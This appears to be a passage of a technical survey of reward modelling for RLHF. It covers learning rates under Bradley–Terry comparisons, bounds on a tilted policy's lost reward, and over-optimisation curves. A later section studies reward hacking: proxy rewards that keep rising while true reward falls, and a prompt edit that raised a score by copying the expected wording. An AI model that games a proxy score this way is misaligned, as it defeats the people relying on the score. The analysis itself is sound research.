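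Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with standard normal coordinates, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards s σ*(θ*·x). The scale s sets how large the reward gaps are relative to the noise in people's choices. At the start of Bradley–Terry training the network predicts a gap near zero for every pair, so the update to a neuron is proportional to

(z − ½)(σ′(w·x₁) x₁ − σ′(w·x₂) x₂).

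What matters is therefore how the average choice depends on each response's projection onto θ*. For small gaps t, the logistic function is

Λ(t) = ½ + t/4 − t³/48 + …

Write u₁ and u₂ for the two projections, so that t = s(σ*(u₁) − σ*(u₂)), and average over x₂. The linear term leaves sσ*(u₁)/4, which has a degree-4 coefficient and nothing lower. The cubic term contains (σ*(u₁) − σ*(u₂))³. Since σ*(u₂) averages zero, this becomes

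σ*(u₁)³ + 72 σ*(u₁) + a constant.

The degree-2 coefficient of σ*(u)³ is −27,648, by the same kind of sum that gave 192 for the square. Multiplying by −s³/48 gives a degree-2 signal of 576s³. The second response's signal has the same size and the opposite sign, and the update subtracts it, so the two contributions add.

Squares of the reward do not contribute, because the logistic function's Taylor series at zero has no even powers after the constant. If the choice probability were linear in the reward gap, the cubic term would also vanish, so there would be no degree-2 signal. The preference link therefore affects how quickly a network finds the direction, as well as whether the fitted reward is correct.

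The formula 576s³ holds only when s is a few thousandths or less, where choices are almost random. Numerical integration gives the signal at larger scales. The last column is again the average squared label, here (z − ½)² = ¼, divided by the square of the signal.

| Reward scale s | Degree-2 signal | Relative number of comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 230 |
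| 1 | 0.17 | 8 |
| Person always picks the better response | 0.19 | 7 |

Clear choices are by far the most useful. When people always pick the better response, the average choice for x₁ is its percentile rank, the share of other responses it beats. Ranking is a strongly nonlinear transformation that compresses the extreme negative rewards that dominate the square, and the signal is exactly (1 − 8e⁻³)/π. The ratio of 7 is not far above the 1.7 for scores at the best temperature in the earlier table. For this link, ordinary Bradley–Terry training should therefore need a number of comparisons roughly proportional to d, with no exponential weights.

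This argument covers only the average update at a random start, so it does not prove that training succeeds. It also assumes that the two responses are independent inputs, but in real data they share a prompt, so part of x₁ and x₂ is the same. The signal could also cancel for some other combination of reward link and preference link. For any preference link, however, the average choice given u₁ is a function of the reward σ*(u₁), so this signal can never start at a degree below the generative exponent.

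The closest general result is in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025), which proves that a two-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn generic multi-index models with normal inputs from about d examples in about d² time, up to logarithmic factors. The result does not depend on one particular activation, loss or link. The first layer must train for more than a constant number of steps to reach this rate. Comparisons under a curved reward link form a two-index model, so the calculation above is consistent with this theorem. Applying the theorem to them would require checking its conditions for binary labels and for two directions that share θ*.

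### Guarantees for deep networks trained on comparisons

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a different kind of guarantee, for deep reward networks trained on actual comparisons. It bounds how far the best-fitting network is from the true reward, and how much reward a policy loses by always picking the response with the highest fitted score.

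They assume that the reward is bounded and smooth, not that it is single-index. The degree of smoothness is b, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. Each prompt has the same finite set of possible responses. The preference link is known and must satisfy a concavity condition, which holds for the Bradley–Terry and probit models and for some models that allow ties. The comparisons must also connect all the responses. If people almost never compare one group of responses with the rest, the data cannot place the two groups on a common scale, and the bound becomes useless.

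Luo and colleagues add a condition on how clear people's preferences are. For each prompt, consider the probability that a person prefers the best response to some other one. The share of prompts on which this probability is within t of ½ must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer close calls. With N comparisons, the expected loss of reward then shrinks at the rate

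N^(−b/((d+2b)(3−2α))),

up to logarithms and a constant that grows with d.

The margin helps because the fitted reward only has to rank the best response first. An error in the fitted reward matters only if it exceeds the gap between the best response and another response, and small gaps are rare under the margin condition. This part of the argument applies to any estimate of the reward. With d = 10 and b = 2, halving the bound takes about 2 million times as many comparisons if α = 0, but this factor falls toward 128 as α approaches 1.

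Large reward gaps also loosen the bound on the fitted reward's error in this analysis. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood over the range of possible gaps. For the Bradley–Terry model, this curvature is 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. When nearly everyone makes the same choice, comparisons provide little information about how large the gap is. This matters for a tilted policy, which depends on the sizes of the gaps, but not for the policy that picks the top response.

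Luo and colleagues ran simulations with 10-dimensional prompts, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons. They made some of the choices ambiguous by redrawing their probabilities between 40% and 60%. As the share of ambiguous choices rose from 10% to 80%, the loss of reward grew and varied more between runs. They also tried networks from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep. Performance improved with size and then declined, but it was almost equally good across a broad range of sizes.

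Assuming only general smoothness makes the rate very slow in high dimensions. With d = 1,000 and b = 2, halving the bound would take about 10¹⁵¹ times as many comparisons, even in the limit of perfectly clear preferences. A single-index reward avoids this growth in the number of comparisons once the network has found the direction.

The theorem also does not cover training. It applies to the network that maximises the likelihood exactly, which gradient descent might never find, and Luo and colleagues place optimisation outside the scope of their study. Higuchi and colleagues do track the weight vectors step by step, but with numerical scores, a two-layer network and a simplified gradient. Proving how many comparisons a reward network needs to find θ* under Bradley–Terry training would require combining the two analyses.

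## Fitting the reward and bounding the policy's loss

Once training has found the feature direction, the network still has to learn the reward link along it. The tilted policy amplifies errors in the fitted reward, and a lower deployment temperature β2 can increase the resulting loss. Higuchi and colleagues bound the reward that the policy loses in terms of β2, the number of examples and the accuracy of the learned directions. Under their bounds, lowering β2 requires much more data, and how much more depends mainly on how they weight the examples.

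### Fitting the readout

After the first stage, Higuchi and colleagues freeze the weight vectors w₁, …, w_N and give each neuron a random bias bⱼ. The fitted reward is

r̂(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Without the biases, all the neurons aligned with θ* would compute nearly the same function, and the readout could only rescale it. Different biases give shifted copies of the activation, which the readout can combine into other functions. If the activation is a quartic polynomial, the readout can combine five copies with different shifts into any polynomial of degree four.

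Only the readout weights aⱼ remain unknown, so this stage is a linear regression. It uses T2 new scored examples and minimises

average of W(x, y) (y − r̂(x))² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ².

The reward fit is a weighted ridge regression. The weight W emphasises examples with high rewards, and the penalty λ keeps the readout weights small. The final policy is the reference policy tilted by exp(r̂(x)/β2).

For polynomial rewards, that policy may not exist. The activation is bounded above, but a negative readout weight flips its sign, so r̂ can grow without limit. If r̂ grows faster than a quadratic, exp(r̂/β2) grows faster than the normal density decays, and the policy's density cannot integrate to one. Higuchi and colleagues avoid this by truncation, keeping only inputs whose projection onto S has length at most R, where S is the space spanned by θ* and all N weight vectors. If S has dimension d_S, R must be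 at least a constant times √d_S, because a standard normal vector in d_S dimensions typically has length about √d_S.

### Splitting the value gap

The value gap is the average true reward of a target policy minus that of the deployed policy. The target is the policy tilted by the true reward at a temperature β*. Higuchi and colleagues keep β* above zero because open-ended generation rarely calls for a single best answer. They split the gap into three parts:

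- Temperature mismatch is the change in average reward when the true-reward policy moves from β* to β2.
- Truncation error is the change when that policy keeps only inputs inside the ball.
- Learning error is the change when r̂ replaces the true reward.

For the temperature mismatch, differentiating the tilted average gives

d E[r*] / d(1/β) = Var[r*],

where r* is the true reward and both moments are under the true-reward policy at temperature β. The mismatch is therefore the integral of this variance from 1/β2 to 1/β*.

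At low temperatures the variance depends only on the shape of the reward link at its peak. Near a peak at u₀, the link is approximately B − c t²ᵖ, where B is the maximum reward and t is the distance from u₀. An ordinary rounded peak has p = 1, and larger values of p mean a flatter peak. The policy's density near the peak is proportional to exp(−c t²ᵖ/β). Let s = c t²ᵖ/β, which is the shortfall from the maximum in units of β. Changing variables from t to s gives a density proportional to

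s^(1/(2p) − 1) exp(−s).

This is a gamma distribution with mean and variance both equal to 1/(2p). The reward therefore falls short of B by β/(2p) on average, and its variance is about β²/(2p). If several peaks are equally high, the policy puts most of its probability on the flattest one at low temperatures. The region where the reward is within β of the maximum has a width proportional to β^(1/(2p)), which for small β is largest at the peak with the largest p.

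Integrating the variance gives a temperature-mismatch term of about (β2 − β*)/(2p). The quartic link from the previous sections equals 6 − (u² − 3)², so its peaks have p = 1. Its average reward is 0 under the reference policy, 5.89 under the true-reward policy at β = 0.2, and 5.95 at β = 0.1. Halving the temperature from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore gains only about 0.05.

The truncation error also shrinks as the temperature falls. If the true-reward policy puts probability q outside the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error to the reward's standard deviation times √q/(1 − q). The standard deviation is proportional to β2 at low temperatures, so the truncation error is at most a constant times β2.

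### From prediction error to lost reward

Learning error is harder to bound because r̂ determines which inputs the policy produces. Higuchi and colleagues connect the two policies by a path. Let e = r̂ − r* be the error, and let πₜ be the truncated policy tilted by r* + te at temperature β2. At t = 0 this is the true-reward policy, and at t = 1 it is the deployed one. Differentiating along the path gives

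d E[r*] / dt = Cov(r*, e) / β2,

with both moments under πₜ. The learning error is minus the integral of this covariance from t = 0 to 1, divided by β2.

An error therefore lowers the average reward only to the extent that r̂ overrates inputs with low true reward relative to those with high true reward. A constant error has no effect, and apart from truncation, neither does an error that depends only on directions perpendicular to θ*, because it is independent of the true reward at every point on the path.

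To turn this into a bound, let ν be the distribution of the regression inputs after weighting, and let M be the largest absolute value of the true reward inside the ball. The true reward is never more than 2M from its mean. Subtracting any constant c from e leaves the covariance unchanged, so

|Cov(r*, e)| ≤ 2M × E_πₜ|e − c| ≤ 2M × √E_ν[(πₜ/ν)²] × √E_ν[(e − c)²].

The last step rewrites the average under πₜ as a weighted average under ν and applies Cauchy–Schwarz. Integrating over t gives Lemma 5.2:

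|learning error| ≤ (2M/β2) × D × (root-mean-square error of r̂ under ν, for the best c).

The coverage factor D is the average of √E_ν[(πₜ/ν)²] over the policies πₜ on the path, where ν is the regression distribution. D is 1 if ν matches every policy on the path, and large if some policy often produces inputs that are rare under ν.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same kind of factor for a single policy, proving that the gap between its learned and true average reward is at most √E[(π/π_train)²] times the root-mean-square training error, where π_train is the distribution on which the reward model was trained. The bound is exact in the three-response example from the first section. At β = 0.25 the policy produced the overrated response C 90.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% under the reference policy, so the factor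 is 28.6. Multiplying this by the root-mean-square training error of 0.126 gives 3.62, which is the actual gap between the learned reward of 3.81 and the true reward of 0.19.

### Weighting by scores or by a surrogate

Higuchi and colleagues first analyse weights based on the observed scores, W = exp(y/β2). These make ν the truncated true-reward policy at β2, which is the start of the path. They also bias the fit, because examples with lucky noise receive more weight. With noise uniform between −τ and τ, the regression's target is not r*(x) but

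r*(x) + τ coth(τ/β2) − β2.

For τ = 1 and β2 = 0.1, this adds 0.9 to every reward, which cancels in the policy.

It would not cancel if some inputs had noisier scores than others. Suppose two inputs have the same true reward, but τ is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other. At β2 = 0.1 the targets differ by 0.5, and the policy multiplies the odds of the noisier input by exp(5), or about 148. Human ratings probably vary in reliability, so weighting by raw scores could teach a policy to prefer responses that raters score erratically.

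Their second scheme avoids this bias by using weights that do not depend on the noise, W = exp(r₀(x)/β2), where r₀ is a surrogate reward. This is closer to practice, where developers can compute weights from a reward model they already have. Updating the surrogate and the fit together would make the problem non-convex, so Higuchi and colleagues propose working in blocks and keeping the surrogate fixed within each block. They analyse a single block, in which r₀ is the network with its original random readout weights.

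One formula covers both schemes. Let the share of examples that receive substantial weight shrink like β2ᵍ as the temperature falls. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the learning error is then at most a constant times

M D [β2^(−1−g/2) (1/N + ε) + β2^(−1−g/4) (T2 δ)^(−1/4)].

The term with 1/N + ε is the approximation error from having finitely many neurons whose overlap with θ* is only 1 − ε. The term with T2 is the sampling error. Because the proof relies on Markov's inequality, raising the confidence from 90% to 99% takes ten times as many examples.

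With score weights, g = 1 + 1/(2p), which gives the paper's Theorem 5.3. An example gets substantial weight if its true reward is within about β2 of the maximum and its noise is within about β2 of τ. The share of inputs near the maximum shrinks like β2^(1/(2p)), and the share of noise values near τ shrinks like β2. For the quartic link, g is 1.5. This agrees with the previous section's table, where the effective share fell from 0.4% at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.013% at 0.01, a factor of about 10^1.5.

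With surrogate weights, the bound in Theorem 5.4 depends on the ratio of the largest weight to the average weight. Corollary 5.5 shows that this ratio is at most a constant times β2^(−d_S), so g is at most d_S.

### Why the number of directions matters

The true reward depends on one projection, so the inputs with nearly maximal reward form thin slabs perpendicular to θ*. A slab's share of the inputs does not depend on how many directions are perpendicular to θ*. The surrogate can vary along every direction in S, so its best inputs may form a small blob around one point. In the worst case, the blob's radius is proportional to β2 and its volume to β2^(d_S). If the surrogate has a rounded peak inside the ball, the radius is proportional to √β2 instead, and g is d_S/2.

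The table shows the changes needed to halve β2 without increasing either part of the bound, with the coverage factor held fixed. The last column uses the earlier result that recovering θ* accurately takes a number of first-stage examples proportional to 1/ε².

| Weights | g | Increase in readout examples | Increase in first-stage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, quartic link | 1.5 | 45 times | 11 times |
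| Surrogate, d_S = 1, rounded peak | 0.5 | 23 times | 6 times |
| Surrogate, d_S = 10, rounded peak | 5 | 512 times | 128 times |
| Surrogate, d_S = 10, worst case | 10 | 16,384 times | 4,096 times |

A surrogate that varied only along θ* would need less extra data than the scores do, because its weights contain no noise. The benefit of low-dimensional structure disappears if the surrogate also varies along many irrelevant directions.

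Training alone does not make d_S small. Only a constant fraction of the neurons recover θ*, and even those keep slightly different components perpendicular to it. With fewer neurons than input dimensions, the directions will almost certainly be linearly independent, so d_S will be N + 1. A network with 100 neurons then has d_S = 101, and halving β2 in the worst case takes about 4 × 10³¹ times as many examples. Adding neurons reduces the approximation error but increases the exponent in this sample requirement.

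A simple remedy, which Higuchi and colleagues do not propose, would be to average the directions of the neurons that have aligned with θ* and use the average as every neuron's direction. These neurons can be identified as a cluster because they point almost the same way, apart from sign. Their average is at least as well aligned with θ* as the worst-aligned neuron in the cluster. With this change, S would have at most two dimensions, and halving β2 would take at most 64 times as many readout examples.

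### The coverage factor also depends on temperature

The comparison holds D fixed for simplicity, but D can change quickly with β2. With score weights, the density of πₜ relative to ν is proportional to exp(te/β2), where e is the error. D is below 1.05 if e varies by no more than β2 across the ball, but can reach about 12 if e varies by 10β2. The regression bound controls the average squared error, not the largest error, so it does not ensure that D is small.

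Surrogate weights can be worse. If r₀ scores the truly best inputs one point below its own maximum, these inputs become rare under ν at low temperatures, and D grows roughly like exp(1/(2β2)). Lowering β2 from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies D by about 12. Since the sampling error shrinks only as T2^(−1/4), offsetting this increase would take about 22,000 times as many examples.

The surrogate that Higuchi and colleagues analyse may be too flat for this to matter. The first stage requires small readout weights, whose contributions partly cancel because their signs are random. If r₀ varies by much less than β2, the weights are nearly equal and the method is close to ordinary regression. That is acceptable for the quartic link, because its peaks are at u = ±1.73, where the reference policy produces plenty of inputs. The reference policy therefore covers the true-reward policy at β = 0.1 with a factor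 of only about 5. The problem could return with several blocks, because later surrogates would have the full scale of the reward.

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also lets coverage depend on how far the policy moves. It requires coverage only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, with a constant that depends on that divergence. Lowering β2 lets the policy move further, so the constant can increase.

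### Choosing the deployment temperature

A language model optimised too hard can lose coherence or stray from the topic, as *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) notes. Higuchi and colleagues turn their bounds into a rule for choosing β2:

1. Choose a target temperature β* and a tolerance for the learning error.
2. Assume an upper limit on the coverage factor at each candidate temperature, and call a temperature admissible if the bound on its learning error is within the tolerance.
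3. Deploy at β* if it is admissible. Otherwise choose the admissible temperature with the smallest bound on temperature mismatch and truncation error.

An artificial example uses the quartic link with 1/N + ε = 0.001, 100 million readout examples, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.5, with M, D and all unknown constants set to 1. The lowest admissible temperature is about 0.11 with score weights and 0.44 with surrogate weights in the worst case for d_S = 10. If the true reward were known, deploying at 0.44 instead of 0.11 would lower the average reward by about 0.2. When sampling error dominates, using ten times as many readout examples lowers the minimum temperature by about a third with score weights, but by only 15% with these surrogate weights.

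Developers cannot apply the rule directly, because they do not know its constants or the coverage limit. With numerical scores they can estimate the policy's true reward instead. They need scored examples from the reference policy that played no part in training. For each candidate β2, they fit r̂ and compute

Σᵢ exp(r̂(xᵢ)/β2) yᵢ / Σᵢ exp(r̂(xᵢ)/β2).

This weighted average estimates the deployed policy's true reward, because the noise has mean zero and does not affect the weights. A practitioner can then choose the temperature with the highest estimate, or the one closest to β* that meets a required reward.

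The estimate is reliable only if enough examples carry weight. The effective share from the previous section, computed with these weights, measures this. For the quartic link at β2 = 0.1, an accurate r̂ gives about 400 effective examples out of 10,000. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, 1,000 examples give about one effective example, and a sample without response C would miss the failure. If the effective number is very low, developers should raise β2 or collect scores for the policy's own outputs.

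### How loose the bounds may be

These results are upper bounds, so a policy may lose less reward than they allow. Lemma 5.2 looks particularly loose at low temperatures. It bounds the true reward's deviation from its mean by 2M, but the reward's standard deviation under the true-reward policy is only about β2/√(2p). At the start of the path, the covariance divided by β2 is therefore at most about 1/√(2p) times the standard deviation of the error, with no factor of 1/β2.

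For the quartic link with R = 4 and β2 = 0.1, M is 163, so the lemma multiplies the prediction error by 3,260, although a factor of 0.71 would be enough at the start of the path. If the whole path behaved like its start, halving β2 would take 2.8 times as many readout examples with score weights, rather than 45 times as many. Higuchi and colleagues prove a version of the lemma in their appendix that keeps the spread of the true reward under πₜ, but use the simpler version in their main theorems. The sharper version would help only if the spread stayed small along the whole path, which again requires a small prediction error along that path.

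The dependence on T2 also seems pessimistic. Halving the sampling error takes 16 times as many examples under these bounds, whereas ordinary regression on fixed features typically takes four times as many. The hidden constants depend on the number of neurons, the frozen directions and the radius R, so adding neurons is not guaranteed to help with a fixed number of examples. M also grows with R, rising from 163 at R = 4 to 9,403 at R = 10 for the quartic link.

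A simpler problem has bounds that match. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider a finite number of prompts and responses, with n noisy scores collected under the reference policy. Their algorithm estimates each reward separately and marks down those with few observations. Let K be the number of prompts times the number of responses times C, where C is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability. They measure the loss in average reward minus the KL penalty. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm's loss is at most of order

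K/(βn) when β is above √(K/n), and √(K/n) when β is below it.

They also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. At fixed coverage, halving the temperature β doubles the number of examples needed when β is high, but doesn't change it when β is low.

The penalised objective explains much of the difference from Higuchi and colleagues' exponents. By the first section's formula for the tilted policy, the penalised loss equals β times the KL divergence between the learned policy and the best one. For small reward errors, this loss is proportional to the squared error divided by β. Higuchi and colleagues measure only reward, which can change in proportion to the error itself, and they fit a continuous function with a neural network. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, but Ji and colleagues' result suggests that low-temperature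 policies do not inherently have a steep data requirement.

The dependence on coverage is harder to avoid. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves a lower bound for KL-regularised problems that is proportional to C. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, C can be as large as exp(1/β), so lowering the temperature β can still raise this bound by increasing C.

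Higuchi and colleagues' bounds also assume an exact tilted policy. For language models, as *Drift* (2025) notes, the normalising constant is often intractable, so reinforcement learning adds its own error. This error may be worse at low temperatures, since Razin and colleagues found that nearly equal scores slow optimisation. For the quartic link at β2 = 0.1, the true reward has a standard deviation of only about 0.07 under the final policy.

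Higuchi and colleagues report no experiments. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) contains the closest test of surrogate weighting. Its method trains a policy for a while, refits the reward model on the original comparisons with new weights, and continues training. Each pair's weight is the joint probability of its two responses under the current policy divided by their joint probability under the initial one. For an exact tilted policy, this ratio is proportional to the exponential of the sum of the two learned rewards divided by the temperature, so the method resembles the block version of surrogate weighting.

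Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with standard PPO, 71.4% with one refit and 73.6% with two, averaged over three runs. However, very little of this gain may come from the weights. To control their variance, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a billion into a weight of 1.02. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the initial one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method with one refit reached 68.6%.

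## How errors in the learned reward become over-optimisation

The bounds in the previous section limit how much reward a policy can lose, but they do not show whether its true reward levels off or falls as the temperature drops. That depends on the kind of error in the learned reward. A wrong feature direction often lowers the true reward by only a constant factor, but a wrong reward link or an omitted feature can push it below its starting value.

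### Four errors under a Gaussian reference policy

The four examples below are illustrative calculations, not published results. In each, inputs under the reference policy have independent standard normal coordinates, and the policy is the exact tilted policy for the learned reward. As in the first section, a linear learned reward with slope s only moves the centre of the distribution, by m = s/β, and the KL divergence is m²/2.

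Suppose the true reward is the projection u onto θ*, and the learned reward is the projection onto a direction whose cosine with θ* is ρ. Moving the centre by m = √(2KL) along the learned direction raises the average true reward by ρ√(2KL). When ρ is positive, this gain grows with KL, so harder optimisation never lowers the true reward. With ρ = 0.8 and KL = 4.5, the gain is 2.4, compared with 3 if the learned direction were correct. A gain of 3 would take a KL of 7.0.

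Now let the true reward be −(u − 3)², which has a maximum of 0 at u = 3 and averages −10 under the reference policy. Suppose the network has learned this link exactly but applies it to a projection v whose correlation with u is 0.9. As β falls towards zero, the policy concentrates at v = 3, where u has mean 2.7 and variance 0.19. The average true reward therefore rises towards −(0.3² + 0.19) = −0.28 and does not later fall.

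The outcome is much worse when the direction is right but the link is wrong. Under the reference policy, the best straight-line fit to −(u − 3)² has slope 6, so the policy's centre is at 6/β and its average true reward is −((6/β − 3)² + 1). As β decreases, this average rises from −10 to −1 at β = 2, where KL = 4.5, then falls back to −10 at β = 1, where KL = 18. It continues to fall without limit while the learned reward keeps rising.

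The last error is an omitted feature. Let the true reward be u − w²/2, where w is a second coordinate, and let the learned reward be u + εw. Under the reference policy w and w² are uncorrelated, so a linear fit should give w no weight, but sampling error will give it a little. Optimisation then moves the policy's centre by 1/β along u and by ε/β along w, so the gain in true reward is 1/β − ε²/(2β²). The largest gain is 2 when ε = 0.5, reached at KL = 10, and 12.5 when ε = 0.2, reached at KL = 325. In both cases, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL at which it peaks.

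The table shows the gain in true reward over the reference policy.

| KL | Linear reward, direction off (ρ = 0.8) | Curved reward, direction off (ρ = 0.9) | Curved reward, straight-line fit | Omitted feature (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

### What makes the true reward fall

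With ε = 0.5, the learned reward u + εw points 27 degrees away from u. The linear reward with ρ = 0.8 was 37 degrees off but never caused a decline, because the true reward in that case was a single-index model, where moving perpendicular to θ* increases KL but doesn't change the true reward. When the true reward also depends on an omitted feature, some of that movement lowers it.

Leaving out a feature does no harm if optimising the policy doesn't change that feature, as when ε = 0. But if u and w have a correlation of 0.5 under the reference policy, a policy that optimises u alone also raises w, and the true reward peaks at KL = 8. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a more general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under suitable assumptions, optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

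In these examples, only a wrong link or an omitted feature makes the true reward decline. An error in direction alone need not do so, though for some links it can. Averaging the true reward over inputs with the same v multiplies its degree-j Hermite coefficient by ρʲ, which smooths the link. The quartic link from earlier sections has only one nonzero coefficient, at degree 4, so the policy's true reward is exactly ρ⁴ times its learned reward and rises with it.

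If the link has a narrow peak, the true reward can instead rise and then fall as β decreases. Let the true reward be 1 when u is between −1 and 1, 2 when u is between 2.95 and 3.05, and 0 elsewhere, and let ρ = 0.9. The true reward rises from 0.68 to 0.85 at β = 0.3, then falls to 0.14 as β approaches zero, because most inputs with v in the narrow band have u outside it.

Accuracy on the reference policy's responses does not show which errors lead to over-optimisation. The linear reward with ρ = 0.8 orders only 80% of random pairs correctly, but it does not lead to over-optimisation. The straight-line fit to −(u − 3)² does, even though it gets a pair wrong only when the two projections add up to more than 6, which happens about once in 90,000 pairs.

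Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways the true reward can change as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement. It also states that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is not always true. For example, if proxy rewards r are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true reward is 1 + cos(log(1 − r)), the tilted policy's true reward keeps oscillating as β falls. The theorem needs some restriction on how often the true reward rises and falls as the proxy reward increases.

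An imperfect proxy can also rise while the true objective stays flat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case from automated prompt editing in which one edit raised a score for the quality of stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but did not improve the system's precision in identifying defects.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

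Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and called these scores gold rewards. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy.

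They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold reward rose and then fell, and for best-of-n it followed

gain = a√KL − b KL,

where a and b depend on the proxy. They often write this as d(α − βd), with d = √KL. They chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, where KL is about 10.

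The straight-line example gives 6√2 √KL − 2KL, which has this form with a = 8.5 and b = 2. The omitted feature with ε = 0.5 also has this form, with a = 1.26 and b = 0.2. We therefore cannot tell from the measured curve which of the two errors a reward model has.

The formulas for a tilted policy match best-of-n but not PPO, even though reinforcement learning is supposed to approximate the tilted policy. For PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, √KL (a − b log √KL), and PPO used much more KL for the same gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It uses samples from the base model to calculate the highest reward achievable at each KL, which an exact tilted policy attains. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n stayed close to this limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of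 PPO) fell well short.

Gao and colleagues attributed the two terms of their formula to different errors. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward always raises the true reward, but by less than the proxy suggests. An error of direction in a linear reward has the same effect. They attributed the falling term mainly to proxies failing outside their training distribution. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn the wrong link and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had smaller b, which fits this explanation.

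Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not raise the gold reward achievable at a given KL. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although this finding may depend on the training settings. The four examples behave the same way because β controls how far the policy moves along the curve but doesn't change the curve's shape. A stronger penalty can therefore prevent a decline caused by a wrong link or an omitted feature, but when only the direction is wrong, it reduces reward without preventing any decline.

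### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance and that more data helped, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove in a simplified model that no method can gain more than

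σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to the prompt.

In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The best of N independent normal rewards exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the limit from data. By a standard inequality, moving a distribution by KL divergence K can raise the mean of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K), which gives the limit from K.

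They also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound. It compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, so the logarithm is only about half as large. They advise letting the KL budget K grow like log(pM), so doubling the data justifies adding only 0.7 to K.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit was slightly worse, at about 95%, when they sampled noisy labels, which changed a third of the preferences.

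These results support logarithmic growth strongly but the square root less strongly. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies.

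The theory does not explain over-optimisation. In the constructed case, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so on average the true reward plateaus as the KL budget grows and never falls. The model also leaves out generalisation from one response to another, which is the advantage of a single-index reward. In the omitted-feature example, ε should shrink like 1/√n with n training examples, so the peak KL grows like n². This is too optimistic, because the example assumes that the reward stays linear in u however far the policy moves. Real reward models probably lie between these two cases, and the experiments suggest that those tested were closer to logarithmic growth.

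### Accuracy among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask where on the reward scale errors do most damage. In their model, the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the proxy rearranges the scores without changing their distribution. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average true reward is

∫ g(s) exp(s/β) ds / ∫ exp(s/β) ds, with both integrals from 0 to 1,

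where g(s) is the true reward of a response with proxy reward s. The exponential gives most of the weight to responses near the top of the proxy scale.

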